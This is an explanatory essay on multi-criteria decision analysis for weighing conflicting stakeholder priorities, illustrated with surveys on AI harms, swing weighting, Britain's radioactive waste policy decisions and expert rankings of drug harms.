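# Reconciling stakeholder weightings when prioritizing AI safety and governance interventions

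## Who weights AI harms differently, and how weights turn into priorities

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in different ways. A model might help a terrorist build a weapon, a hiring program might reject good applicants because of their race, and a few companies might come to control much of the economy. Governments, companies and charitable funders have many possible interventions to reduce such harm, such as testing models before release, making companies report incidents and compensating victims, but they cannot do them all at once. They also answer to stakeholders, the people and groups with a claim to be heard because a decision affects them or because they must pay for it or carry it out. Stakeholders disagree about which harms matter most.

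Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for problems of this kind. Analysts score each option on several criteria, each of which is one kind of harm or benefit, and then combine the scores. Combining them usually takes weights, which are numbers that set how much a fixed improvement on one criterion counts relative to fixed improvements on the others. A stakeholder's weighting is their full set of weights, which add up to 1. When weightings conflict and the decision-maker needs a single list of priorities, the list will go against some group's weighting, and the decision-maker has to be able to explain the result to that group.

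### How far experts and the public disagree

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 short statements on AI's next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 19 among experts and 35 among the public. The average benefit ratings were 15 and −5. Both groups rated overall value negatively on average, but the public's rating was lower (−20, compared with −4 among experts).

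Experts and the public agree much more on which topics are worse than others. Across the 71 statements, the two groups' average value ratings correlate at 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A regulator that only wanted to rank the topics would get a fairly similar order from either group.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how people trade risk against benefit, by checking how well each person's risk and benefit ratings predict their overall verdict. Benefit ratings predicted the verdict 3.2 times as strongly as risk ratings among experts, and 1.95 times as strongly among the public. These ratios are the closest that surveys of this kind come to measuring weights, but they still fall some way short, because they come from comparing people with one another rather than from asking anyone to give up a benefit to avoid a risk. The expert ratio is also imprecise, since the standard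 error on the experts' risk coefficient is nearly a third of the coefficient.

An earlier comparison is more useful for setting priorities because it measured likelihood and impact separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered US voters and 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated 18 scenarios, including biased hiring and lending, lost privacy, terrorist attacks and human extinction. They used one slider for the chance of each scenario within a decade or two, and another for its impact, from negligible to catastrophic. Voters rated both higher than the researchers did, and the gap was about twice as wide for impact as for likelihood (0.65 against 0.31 on the statistical model's scale). Both groups thought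 existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse. Relative to other risks, voters rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as more damaging than the researchers did. The survey team emailed 8,000 experts to get 118 respondents, so those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

Later surveys find the same gap in optimism between experts and the public. Pew Research Center questioned 5,410 US adults in August 2024, along with a separate group of AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the adults. But similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and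 AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, during 2025. About 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. Both groups named much the same problem areas, with the reliability of information as the leading worry, but 31% of practitioners and only 4% of the public would allow AI to be trained on copyrighted material without the owner's consent. The survey used a convenience sample, and 30% of the respondents counted as the public worked in technology.

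On the speed of AI development the old contrast has weakened. In 2023 the voters wanted a slower pace than the experts did. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, Americans still wanted to slow development without stopping it. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. And in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories choose themselves, and the surveys used different questions, so none of this measures a trend. A decision-maker should still stop assuming that the experts will be on the side of speed. (For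 a ranking of risks by experts alone there is the Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds, that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran with 272 of them.)

### Likelihood, value and effectiveness

Suppose one official gives a harm a 10% chance of happening and a severity of 20 out of 100, while a colleague gives it a 2% chance and a severity of 100. When they multiply probability by severity, both get a priority score of 2, even though they disagree about how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

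A priority score usually combines three judgements: how likely a harm is, how much it would matter, and how much of it an intervention would prevent. Weights concern only the second.

Brauner and colleagues' average ratings for single statements show that experts and the public can disagree for different reasons. On the statement that AI "destroys many jobs", the two groups gave similar ratings for likelihood (57 for experts and 46 for the public) and risk (46 and 49). Yet the experts put the overall value at +3 and the public at −34. Better forecasts of job losses would do little to close that gap. On "destroys humanity", the likelihood ratings were far apart, at −76 for experts and −20 for the public. The experts rated the outcome as worse than the public did (−81 against −43), although Brauner and colleagues state the reverse in their discussion. The public's extra worry here therefore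 looks like a difference in beliefs about likelihood.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that researchers should study what would cause a harm when people disagree about its likelihood, and trace its effects when they disagree about its impact. That is sensible, but an impact rating combines a guess about facts, such as how many people would lose their savings, with a judgement of how much those losses matter compared with, say, a wrongful arrest. Evidence can correct the guess but can't determine how to rank savings against liberty.

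Neither survey asked how well any particular intervention would work. Two officials may agree that an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely but would be terrible, and still disagree about whether to prioritize pre-release testing because one doubts it would catch the dangerous model. Someone who cares most about catastrophe can, without contradicting themselves, vote to spend the money on a smaller harm that has a reliable remedy.

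Keeping the three apart matters most to the group that loses. If officials set aside its favoured intervention because they thought the harm unlikely, the group can ask to see the forecast, and can ask them to reconsider when the data change. If it lost because officials weighted the harms differently, there may be no mistake to point to, and they need to justify the decision another way. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) separates the roles for a similar reason. Subject experts judge how each option performs, without bringing in their own preferences. "Decision stakeholders" supply the preferences, and analysts should not rely on them to judge performance. One person may hold both roles. This will happen often with AI, because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them.

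### The additive score

A hypothetical regulator can afford one of three interventions: testing models before release, setting up redress for people harmed by AI incidents, or enforcing competition and protecting workers. Its three criteria are catastrophic misuse, harm to individuals, and concentration of power. On each criterion, its subject experts score the interventions from 0 to 100, giving the best of the three 100 and the worst 0.

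| Intervention | Catastrophic misuse | Harm to individuals | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Incident redress | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Competition and worker protection | 50 | 0 | 100 |

An option's additive score is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

If security officials weight the criteria 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, testing scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 70. Redress scores 0 + 40 + 5 = 45, and competition and worker protection scores 25 + 0 + 10 = 35.

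A score of zero means "worst of the three", so an intervention that gets one may still do some good. Only the differences between totals are meaningful, so a total of 70 is not twice as good as a total of 35. Adding the scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. For example, testing does nothing specific about concentrated power, but this barely affects the officials' total for it.

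Adding scores up also requires that a stakeholder can score the options on one criterion without knowing how they did on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2009), then the British government's main manual on the subject, calls this mutual preference independence. Choosing wine with dinner fails the test, because most people want to know the main course first. In a workshop, a participant who keeps answering "it depends" is a warning sign that the scores may not be independent.

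*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the condition can be violated. To choose ten harms from AI in the news media for a survey of laypeople, the researchers took a weighted average of each harm's ratings, from 1 to 5, for severity, plausibility, magnitude and effect on vulnerable groups. Severity had a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. A harm with the lowest plausibility and a 5 on everything else therefore gets 4.2, the same as a harm with the highest plausibility and a 4 on everything else. But how much severity should count surely depends on whether the harm could happen at all, which is why risk analysts normally multiply by likelihood instead of adding it.

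Barnett and colleagues' next step was better. One of them, a policy expert, considered which harms on the list policy could plausibly address, and replaced clickbait, changing job roles and opinion monopoly in the top ten with bias, missing fact-checks and overreliance on AI. Because they judged effectiveness in a separate, visible step, readers who disagree with that judgment can see which three harms it removed.

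### Swing weighting

The security officials' weights have to come from somewhere. Most specialists now use swing weighting, which asks how much it matters to move from the worst level to the best level on each criterion. It goes like this:

1. For each criterion, write down the worst and the best level that the options reach.
2. Imagine an option that sits at the worst level on everything. Ask the stakeholder which single criterion they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points.
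3. Ask how much each other swing is worth by comparison. A swing worth half as much gets 50.
4. Add up the points and divide each number by the total.

The officials most want the swing on catastrophic misuse, so they give it 100 points. They give 80 to the swing on harm to individuals and 20 to the swing on concentration of power. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

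The weight therefore depends on the options as well as on the person. The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual describes a car buyer who cares about price but whose shortlisted cars differ by only £200. Price should get a low weight in that case, and a higher one if the difference were £2,000. Safety can get less weight than maintenance costs if all the cars are about equally safe. In another example from the manual, a father buying a toaster with his family cares most about even toasting, until his daughter points out that every toaster on their list toasts evenly. Evenness gets 15 points out of 100, and the £12 spread in price gets 30.

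Suppose a stakeholder rates the importance of privacy as 9 on a questionnaire's scale from 1 to 10. This year, the regulator is comparing interventions that differ by up to a million in the number of medical records they keep from leaking. Next year, the interventions differ by at most a thousand. In both years, the best option scores 100 on privacy and the worst scores 0, so a weight based on the 9 makes a difference of a thousand records next year count as much as a difference of a million this year.

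A stakeholder who values every record equally would want a very different adjustment. Suppose the million-record swing rates 100 points and the only other criterion rates 50. Privacy then has a weight of 100/150, or 0.67. The thousand-record swing rates a thousandth as much, or 0.1 points, while the other criterion still rates 50, so the weight of privacy falls to 0.002 even though the stakeholder's values haven't changed. Without a stated range, the 9 is consistent with either weight and any weight between them.

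The Government Analysis Function accordingly rejects weighting a criterion by its name alone as "not a valid approach", but the practice remains common. Barnett and colleagues gave severity a weight of 0.4 because of its general relevance to risk mitigation, without considering how much the severity scores of their harms differed. A related problem arises when people rate harms without having to choose between them. In the German survey, the public gave "reduces our need for interpersonal relationships" a lower average value (−49) than "destroys humanity" (−43), though few respondents would choose the end of humanity over the loss of their friendships. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such quick ratings capture feelings more than considered judgement, so the ratings are good evidence of what worries people but a poor basis for weights.

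### Three weightings and a tie

The hypothetical regulator consults two more groups. Consumer advocates give the swings 20, 100 and 80 points, and labour representatives give them 80, 20 and 100. Everyone accepts the subject experts' scores for the interventions, so the groups differ only in their weights.

| Group | Weights (misuse, individuals, power) | Testing | Redress | Competition and worker protection |
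|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 70 | 45 | 35 |
| Consumer advocates | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Labour representatives | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 45 | 35 | 70 |
| Average of the three weightings | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each group's favourite intervention scores 70 and its last choice scores 35. Averaging the groups' weights gives each criterion a weight of one third, and all three interventions then score 50. Averaging the groups' scores instead gives the same result, because each score is a weighted sum.

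The tie results from the example's tidy numbers, and real scores would seldom balance so exactly. But averaging also hides how much the groups disagree, which would matter in a real case. No group scores any intervention at 50, and none is indifferent to the choice. If the regulator breaks the tie in favour of testing, the consumer advocates will want to know why their last choice won, and the regulator can't use the averaged score to explain it.

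### Who counts, for how much, and whether to combine

Whoever chooses which stakeholders to include can determine which intervention wins without changing any scores or weights. If the regulator leaves out the labour representatives and averages the two remaining weightings, redress wins. Leaving out the consumer advocates makes testing win, and leaving out the security officials makes competition and worker protection win. The winning score is 57.5 in each case.

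Official guidance does not settle whose preferences should count. The Department for Communities and Local Government lists experts, ministers, senior officials, public opinion and the people directly affected as possible sources. It suggests the informed preferences of people as a whole as a broadly satisfactory standard, but concedes that "the choice is ultimately political". Stakeholders also bring their own criteria. In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the columnist Duncan Weldon says the main concerns in financial markets are overvalued AI companies and too much money in too few of them, in a year when the largest cloud companies look set to invest around $800 billion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 18 scenarios include a financial meltdown, but the example they gave respondents was automated trading gone wrong. An investor who fears a crash in AI shares would have found no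 slider for it, and omitting a criterion in effect gives it a weight of zero.

The result also depends on how much each group counts, and neither equal weight per group nor equal weight per person is a neutral choice. If the security officials count double, testing ranks first with 55, against 48.75 for redress and 46.25 for competition and worker protection. Pooling everyone in the German survey would give the public far more weight than the experts, because the researchers recruited about nine times as many members of the public as experts. Some methods leave the choice to the user. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking categories of AI harm, requires users to order stakeholder groups by the severity of harm to them. Its illustrative order runs from artists at the bottom, through workers, to the general public at the top. The paper describes the numbers as arbitrary and lets users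 rearrange the groups.

In practice, rank often determines whose weights count. In the group procedure described by the Department for Communities and Local Government, participants first write down their weights without discussion. They then reveal them, and those with the highest and lowest weights explain their reasoning. After the discussion, a smaller subset sets the final weight, usually the decision-maker, the decision-maker's representatives or the most senior people present. The Government Analysis Function likewise considers it often appropriate to limit weighting to people with a strategic view of the problem. Groups outside that subset can argue their case and check whether they persuaded anyone, but their own weights are not included in the calculation.

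A decision-maker can also decline to combine the weightings. Where there is no consensus, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends carrying two or more sets of weights forward in parallel, since people who disagree on weights can sometimes agree on an option. British public spending rules let officials use combined scores from MCDA to cut down a long list of options, but require cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

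Parallel weightings help when some option is robust, meaning that it ranks at or near the top under every weighting stakeholders hold. The invented regulator has no such option, because each of its interventions comes last for some group. Voting would not settle the choice either, because two of the three groups prefer testing to redress, two prefer redress to competition and worker protection, and two prefer competition and worker protection to testing. This pattern is called a majority cycle.

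## Choosing a radioactive waste policy in Britain, 2003 to 2006

The British government faced this problem when it had to choose a policy for radioactive waste. Britain's nuclear power stations, fuel reprocessing and weapons programme have produced, or will produce, about 478,000 cubic metres of the more dangerous kinds, five times the volume of London's Royal Albert Hall. In 2003, after earlier attempts had failed, the government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again. *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (CoRWM, 2006) describes those failures. Local protests ended test drilling for high-level waste, trade unions and Greenpeace helped stop dumping at sea, and councils and residents in eastern England blocked plans to bury waste there.

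Two decision analyses followed. The first, for the waste company Nirex in 1988, ended in a planning refusal. The second was CoRWM's, and the government accepted CoRWM's recommendations. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, guided the weighting in both, using the same software, so the method explains little of the difference in outcome.

### Nirex's weights

Nirex had 12 possible sites for a deep repository and wanted a shortlist to investigate. Phillips later described the work to a public inquiry in *Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Recommending Sites to be Investigated for Their Suitability*. Twelve people set the scores and weights over five meetings. They were Nirex staff and the geologists, safety assessors, transport specialists and planning consultants advising the company. No residents or environmental groups took part. Phillips instead invited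 the participants to role-play such stakeholders while listing what mattered.

The group scored the sites on 30 criteria under four headings. It gave costs a weight of 100, robustness (which included how predictable the rock was) 20, safety 10 and environment 10. Costs therefore had 71% of the total weight and safety 7%.

Phillips told the inquiry that these were swing weights, so they did not make cost ten times as important as safety. That is right, but the group still needed a price for a life to compare the two swings. It chose £300,000, twice what the National Radiological Protection Board then recommended. Accidental deaths among workers could range from 0 to 45, a swing worth £13.5 million at that price, while repository operating costs could vary by £3.3 billion. The weights on those two criteria, 0.14% and 32.47%, are in roughly the same proportion.

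The group also tried other weightings, including its own guesses at how a local community and a national environmental body would see things. These are the total scores for four of the sites:

| Site | Base case | Equal weights | Local view | National environmental view | Economic view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellafield B | 87 | 77 | 71 | 72 | 88 |
| Site 6 | 85 | 80 | 68 | 77 | 86 |
| Dounreay | 81 | 76 | 60 | 74 | 82 |
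| Offshore West, deep | 55 | 64 | 83 | 68 | 50 |

Phillips described the group's recommendations as robust under widely different weights. That is fair for the shortlist as a whole, but not for Sellafield B's place at the top. Sellafield B came first among all the sites only in the base case and the economic view, where costs had most of the weight. It came fifth in the national environmental view, where Site 6 came first.

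The group had recommended shortlisting Sellafield B, either Site 6 or the similar Site 7, and either Dounreay or Site 2. Nirex's board instead chose Sellafield B, Dounreay and Site 2. In the *Assessor's Report* (1996), Colin Knipe, the engineering geologist who advised the inquiry's inspector, called the omission of Sites 6 and 7 a significant shortcoming because their type of geology had consistently scored well. Knipe also found that Sellafield B had joined the list late, after Nirex had cut about 120 sites to 39 on geology alone. He would have expected it to drop out early if it had gone through the same process as the others. When the group replaced its best guesses with pessimistic scores, Sellafield B fell from first to fifth.

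By then Nirex had applied to build an underground laboratory near Sellafield, Cumbria County Council had refused permission, and the company had appealed. The inquiry sat for 66 days in 1995 and 1996. It let objectors challenge the weights some seven years after the group had set them, but Phillips's evidence identified most of the rejected sites only by number. *Appeal by United Kingdom Nirex Limited*, the report by the inspector, McDonald, concluded that the public could not judge Nirex's choice without outline profiles of the alternatives, including their locations, and that Nirex should publish these before anyone granted permission, even though they would cause alarm. The environment secretary dismissed the appeal in a letter of 17 March 1997 (Hansard, 1997). The full list of 12 sites stayed secret until a freedom of information release in June 2005, which *Revealed* (Morris, 2005) reported.

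Andrew Stirling, appearing for Greenpeace, argued at the inquiry that the weights should represent wider society's. Phillips doubted that such a set exists, since different groups hold different weights. That seems right, but the disagreement is a reason to ask the groups for their weights instead of guessing.

### Screening before weighting

Dietz and Morton (2009), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, describe the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), whose members included people who had spent much of their careers in the nuclear industry, opponents of British nuclear policy, a lawyer and a lay member. (Morton was one of the consultants who ran CoRWM's multi-criteria decision analysis, or MCDA.) The committee worked for two and a half years and took its main decisions in public.

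CoRWM began with 15 options, including firing the waste into the Sun and burying it in ice sheets. It drew up nine pass/fail criteria to shorten the list, such as whether an option lacked proof of concept, broke international treaties or placed an unacceptable burden on future generations. People suggested more criteria during the first public consultation, and CoRWM adopted one, which ruled out doing abroad what Britain could do at home.

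Four of the 15 options were treatments for waste, not ways of managing it in the long term. The committee also split storage into long-term interim storage and storage forever, which left 12 options to screen. It rejected eight, unanimously in every case except disposal under the seabed, where two members dissented. The remaining four were interim storage, geological disposal, phased geological disposal (which keeps the repository open for up to several hundred years before sealing it) and near-surface disposal of short-lived waste. CoRWM divided these into 14 variants, partly in response to the public. For example, it added stores at or near the sites where the waste already was because many people wanted less transport of waste.

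Screening of this kind is a threshold rule, since it judges each option against a fixed standard and not against the others. It avoids unnecessary scoring, because no cost saving could have justified an option that broke a treaty. But some of CoRWM's screening criteria were value judgements about trade-offs. Indefinite storage failed partly because members thought its burden on future generations unacceptable, and they later weighted "burden on future generations" as a criterion. For anyone who wanted to keep the waste in view indefinitely, the preferred option was therefore gone before the weighting began. CoRWM published its reasons and consulted on the shortlist, so they could see how it had been eliminated. Few respondents asked for an eliminated option to be restored.

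### Scores from specialists, weights from the committee

Specialists scored the variants on 27 sub-criteria, which CoRWM grouped under 11 headings. CoRWM invited people from the nuclear industry, the regulators and environmental groups. Fewer people from environmental groups came than it had hoped, especially to the safety workshop, and it conceded that this may have made agreement on the scores look stronger than it was. CoRWM published the scores for comment and used the replies in later tests.

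CoRWM consulted four citizens' panels, a national forum of interest groups, round tables at eight nuclear sites, 15 schools and several thousand people who met in groups with a discussion guide about the weights. The committee's members set the final weights themselves at a decision conference, a meeting of several days in which an impartial facilitator helps a group build a model of its judgements. They used swing weighting, in public, with the consultation results in front of them. The table shows their weights as percentages, next to a second set that CoRWM used to test the views of environmental groups.

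| Criterion | CoRWM's weights | Environmental groups' test case |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Implementability | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Socio-economic effects | 0.9 | 0.6 |

CoRWM called its weights largely consistent with many of the views it had collected. One exception was the environment, which the discussion groups ranked first and the committee ranked sixth. Some of that gap may exist because the groups rated importance in general, while the members set swing weights, which also reflect how much the options differ on each criterion. That also explains the 1.7% weight for amenity, since noise and traffic differed little between types of facility before anyone had chosen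 a site.

Two of the 11 headings, cost and public safety after 300 years, have no weight. Cost had carried 71% of the weight in Nirex's analysis, but CoRWM tested it separately because the estimates were very uncertain and differed less between options than it had expected. CoRWM did not think that anyone could count on keeping stores under control for more than 300 years, so it compared storage and disposal only over that period. It assessed the later safety of disposal outside the model, so the weighted scores left out the risk that opponents of burial feared most.

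### Which conclusions changed with the weights

For high-level waste, every form of geological disposal outscored every form of storage. Phased disposal came first, with ordinary geological disposal close behind. Disposal scored higher mainly because the specialists thought it left less for later generations to do and would be safer if society lost control of the site. The result did not change when the weight on future burdens was halved, or when the highest cost estimates for disposal were paired with the lowest for storage.

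CoRWM then took the highest and lowest weights and scores that each sector favoured in the consultation responses, and built a "limiting case" for each sector from these extremes. Geological disposal stayed ahead of storage in every case. The gap was smallest in the environmental groups' case, where underground stores near the existing sites finished just behind geological disposal. Phased disposal dropped below some of the storage options.

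The environmental groups' case was a less severe test of the weights than it sounds. CoRWM had calculated that storage would overtake disposal if flexibility had about 35% of the total weight, and it acknowledged that flexibility had sometimes seemed much more important in its discussions than its 16% implied. But in the environmental groups' case flexibility has only 15.6%, slightly less than in the committee's own weighting, because the points for environment, amenity and implementability rose along with those for flexibility.

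The case also changed scores and weights together. It assumed that disposal would leave as great a burden as storage, in case a repository leaked, and that phased disposal was no more flexible than ordinary disposal. This showed whether disposal still came out ahead under both changes, but an environmental group could not learn from the result whether its values or its doubts about the engineering had brought it close to winning.

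Other conclusions were more fragile. For uranium, which is less hazardous and might be useful as fuel, small changes to the weights on burden and flexibility would have put a central underground store first. The order of the two leading types of disposal depended on the score for flexibility. Some specialists rated phased disposal as very flexible because people could still remove the waste, and this put it ahead. Most committee members doubted that anyone ever would remove it, and with a low flexibility score phased disposal would have fallen behind.

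So geological disposal was nearly a robust option for the most dangerous waste. It ranked first or a close second under the committee's weights and under weights built from its critics' views, a much stronger result than anyone could have claimed for Sellafield B.

### Counting the weightings

CoRWM tested a few weightings that stood for real groups, whereas stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis samples the full range of possible weightings. A computer draws thousands at random, calculates every option's additive score under each, and records which option comes first. An option's acceptability index is the share of these weightings under which it comes first. Analysts also average the weightings under which an option wins, to show people what they would have to care about to choose it.

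Phillips's evidence has enough numbers to try this on Nirex's sites. It includes each site's scores for costs, robustness and impact, which combines safety and environment equally. With only three criteria, the possible weightings form a triangle, so measuring the area in which each site comes first can replace the random draws. Site 6 comes first in about 41% of the triangle, Sellafield B in 25%, a small island in 24% and the deep offshore site in 7%. The weightings under which Sellafield B comes first average 61% for costs, 10% for robustness and 29% for impact. Those for Site 6 average 25%, 33% and 42%. A resident of west Cumbria could have seen from this that Sellafield B was mainly the choice of people who put cost first.

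The shares don't measure stakeholder support, because the method counts every weighting equally, whether or not anyone holds it. Every site's share would also change if analysts treated safety and environment as two separate criteria. Analysts can partly address these problems by counting only the weightings that stakeholders consider reasonable. If impact must weigh at least as much as costs, Site 6 ranks first under about 58% of the remaining weightings and Sellafield B under about 12%.

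The method also cannot produce agreement when no option is robust. For the hypothetical AI regulator, testing, redress, and competition and worker protection would each rank first under exactly a third of all weightings.

### Uncertain scores

Dietz and Morton think CoRWM dealt better with values than with uncertainty. They compare it with the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, which appeared three months later and used explicit probabilities. They argue that CoRWM would have benefited from some use of explicit probabilities, and the Stern Review from more public consultation.

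The criticism seems fair. Trying a high score and a low one shows whether a ranking can flip, but not how likely that is. Nirex's analysis is a warning, since pessimistic scores alone moved Sellafield B down four places. Random draws could help here too, because a computer can vary the scores along with the weights.

CoRWM argued in its defence that such models are aids to thinking and do not provide the right answer. Its independent evaluator acknowledged the limitations but judged the analysis valid and useful. The model did not cover the largest uncertainty, whether a repository would still contain the waste thousands of years from now, so the committee had to judge that separately.

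### Storage and disposal as a package

It did so in a second, "holistic" assessment, in which members compared whole options without scoring them by criterion. They had heard from specialist panels on the long-term safety of repositories, how long storage facilities last and what one generation owes another. For high-level waste, spent fuel, intermediate-level waste and plutonium, a large majority leaned towards some form of geological disposal, which had also scored better in the model. A minority preferred storage, because they doubted the long-term safety of burial or wanted to leave later generations a choice.

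At a private meeting before the final public sessions in April 2006, one member proposed a "rough strategy" that everyone might be able to support. The minority would have lost a vote. The strategy described geological disposal as the best approach on present knowledge, but acknowledged that social and ethical objections might delay agreement on it for some time. A repository would take decades to build even without objections, so the plan had to include secure interim storage. The committee strengthened this part so that the stores would be adequate if the repository was late or never built. It also added more research, including on alternatives, and said that only communities that volunteered should host a facility, with a right to withdraw up to a set point. The committee took no position on new nuclear power stations, so opponents of nuclear power could accept the plan without endorsing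 more waste.

The package worked partly because storage and disposal don't compete for most of this century, since the waste has to be stored while people find a site and dig the repository. An AI regulator with money for one intervention can't combine options this way unless it can do one now and commit to another later.

The whole committee endorsed the draft, though one member recorded a fundamental concern that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal. All the members preferred to seal the repository early, but majorities on the citizens' panels had favoured the phased version, and some members did not want to overrule them. Members never agreed on whether to recommend early sealing, so they stated only their preference. Environmental groups supported many parts of the package but mostly still opposed burial. CoRWM could show them the test of their own weights,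 a storage programme that did not depend on the repository, and later points at which others could reconsider the decision.

*Nuclear risk management on stage* (2009), an account by analysts who worked on the MCDA, calls the recommendations "remarkably well-received". The government accepted them within months and by the following year was consulting on how to find a site in partnership with willing communities (World Nuclear News, *Consultation on waste site selection begins*).

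Finding a site has been slow. In 2023 the developers withdrew from Allerdale in Cumbria because it had too little suitable rock, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *How we'll evaluate a site to host a geological disposal facility*. Only East Lincolnshire, Mid Copeland and South Copeland remained in the search when World Nuclear News published *UK's search for geological disposal site narrows potential locations*. The two Copeland communities are in the same part of Cumbria where Nirex had wanted to dig.

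## Ranking drugs and health services by harm and benefit

CoRWM scored the government's options for dealing with its waste. When Phillips helped apply the same method to drugs a few years later, the group scored the drugs themselves. Critics asked what a government could do with such a list, and some of the same researchers later switched to scoring drug policies. Agencies that choose health services already compare options, but they face a further difficulty because money spent on one service can't be spent on another.

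### Twenty drugs in one day

In late 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked the government drugs adviser David Nutt over his views on how harmful different drugs are (Medical Xpress, *Revisiting the David Nutt debate*, 2011). Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a group of experts outside government. In June 2010 its members and two invited specialists met for a day to score 20 drugs, from heroin to magic mushrooms. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes how they scored them.

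The government's advisory council had drawn up the 16 criteria in 2009. Nine cover harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven cover harm to others, such as injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost. On each criterion, the group gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the rest against it. Zero meant no harm, so a score of 50 meant half as harmful as the worst drug on that criterion.

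The group used swing weighting, with each swing running from no harm to the harm done by the worst drug. Among physical harms to users, it gave a weight of 100 to deaths that a drug causes indirectly, for example through road accidents, lung cancer or suicide, and 80 to deaths from the drug's own toxicity. After weighting the criteria within each cluster this way, the group compared the top criteria across clusters. Economic cost had the largest final weight, 12.8%, followed by injury with 11.5% and crime with 10.2%. Harm to users had 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%.

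These drugs had the four highest totals:

| Drug | Harm to users (maximum 46) | Harm to others (maximum 54) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

Powder cocaine scored 27, tobacco 26, cannabis 20 and ecstasy 9. The totals have almost no correlation (0.04) with how British law classifies the drugs.

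Alcohol ranked first because of its harm to others, but it stays first under a wide range of weights. Crack overtakes it only if harm to users gets nearly 70% of the weight. Heroin overtakes it only if the weight on one of the two criteria for deaths rises by more than 15 percentage points. Someone who thinks drug law should consider only harm to users would rank alcohol fourth.

For five drugs, the group's toxicity scores also correlate with death records at 0.98 or higher. But many of the criteria had no data to check the scores against, and Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that no data could validate the weights.

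### The European rating

Nutt and Phillips later guided 40 experts from 21 European countries in rating the same drugs on the same criteria. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50. *An MCDA framework for evaluating and appraising government policy for psychoactive drugs* (Phillips, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.993 between the British and European totals. Phillips took this as evidence that such judgements are reliable and valid when a workshop is well run.

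The close match between the British and European drug scores is weak evidence that independent groups would agree. In *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy*, Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues describe the European exercise as a partial rescoring of the British model. The individual scores were identical in 293 of 320 cases, which would be remarkable for two groups working independently on a 100-point scale.

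The Europeans did set all the weights afresh, so the comparison is more useful as a test of the weights. They gave crime 2.9% where the British group had given it 10.2%, and harm to users 53% instead of 46%, but the ranking barely changed. Similarly, *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* reports that applying the European weights made no relevant difference to how either drug users or addiction specialists ranked 13 substances.

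So people who disagree moderately about weights can probably accept much the same ranking. The public might disagree more, though. Nutt and colleagues said they would try weights from the public, but both the British and the European weights came from experts Nutt's committee had brought together.

### What the totals mix together

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected to the whole idea of using harm rankings to decide how to schedule drugs. Scheduling a drug means putting it on a legal list of controlled substances, which is effectively a form of prohibition. Several of their objections would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights.

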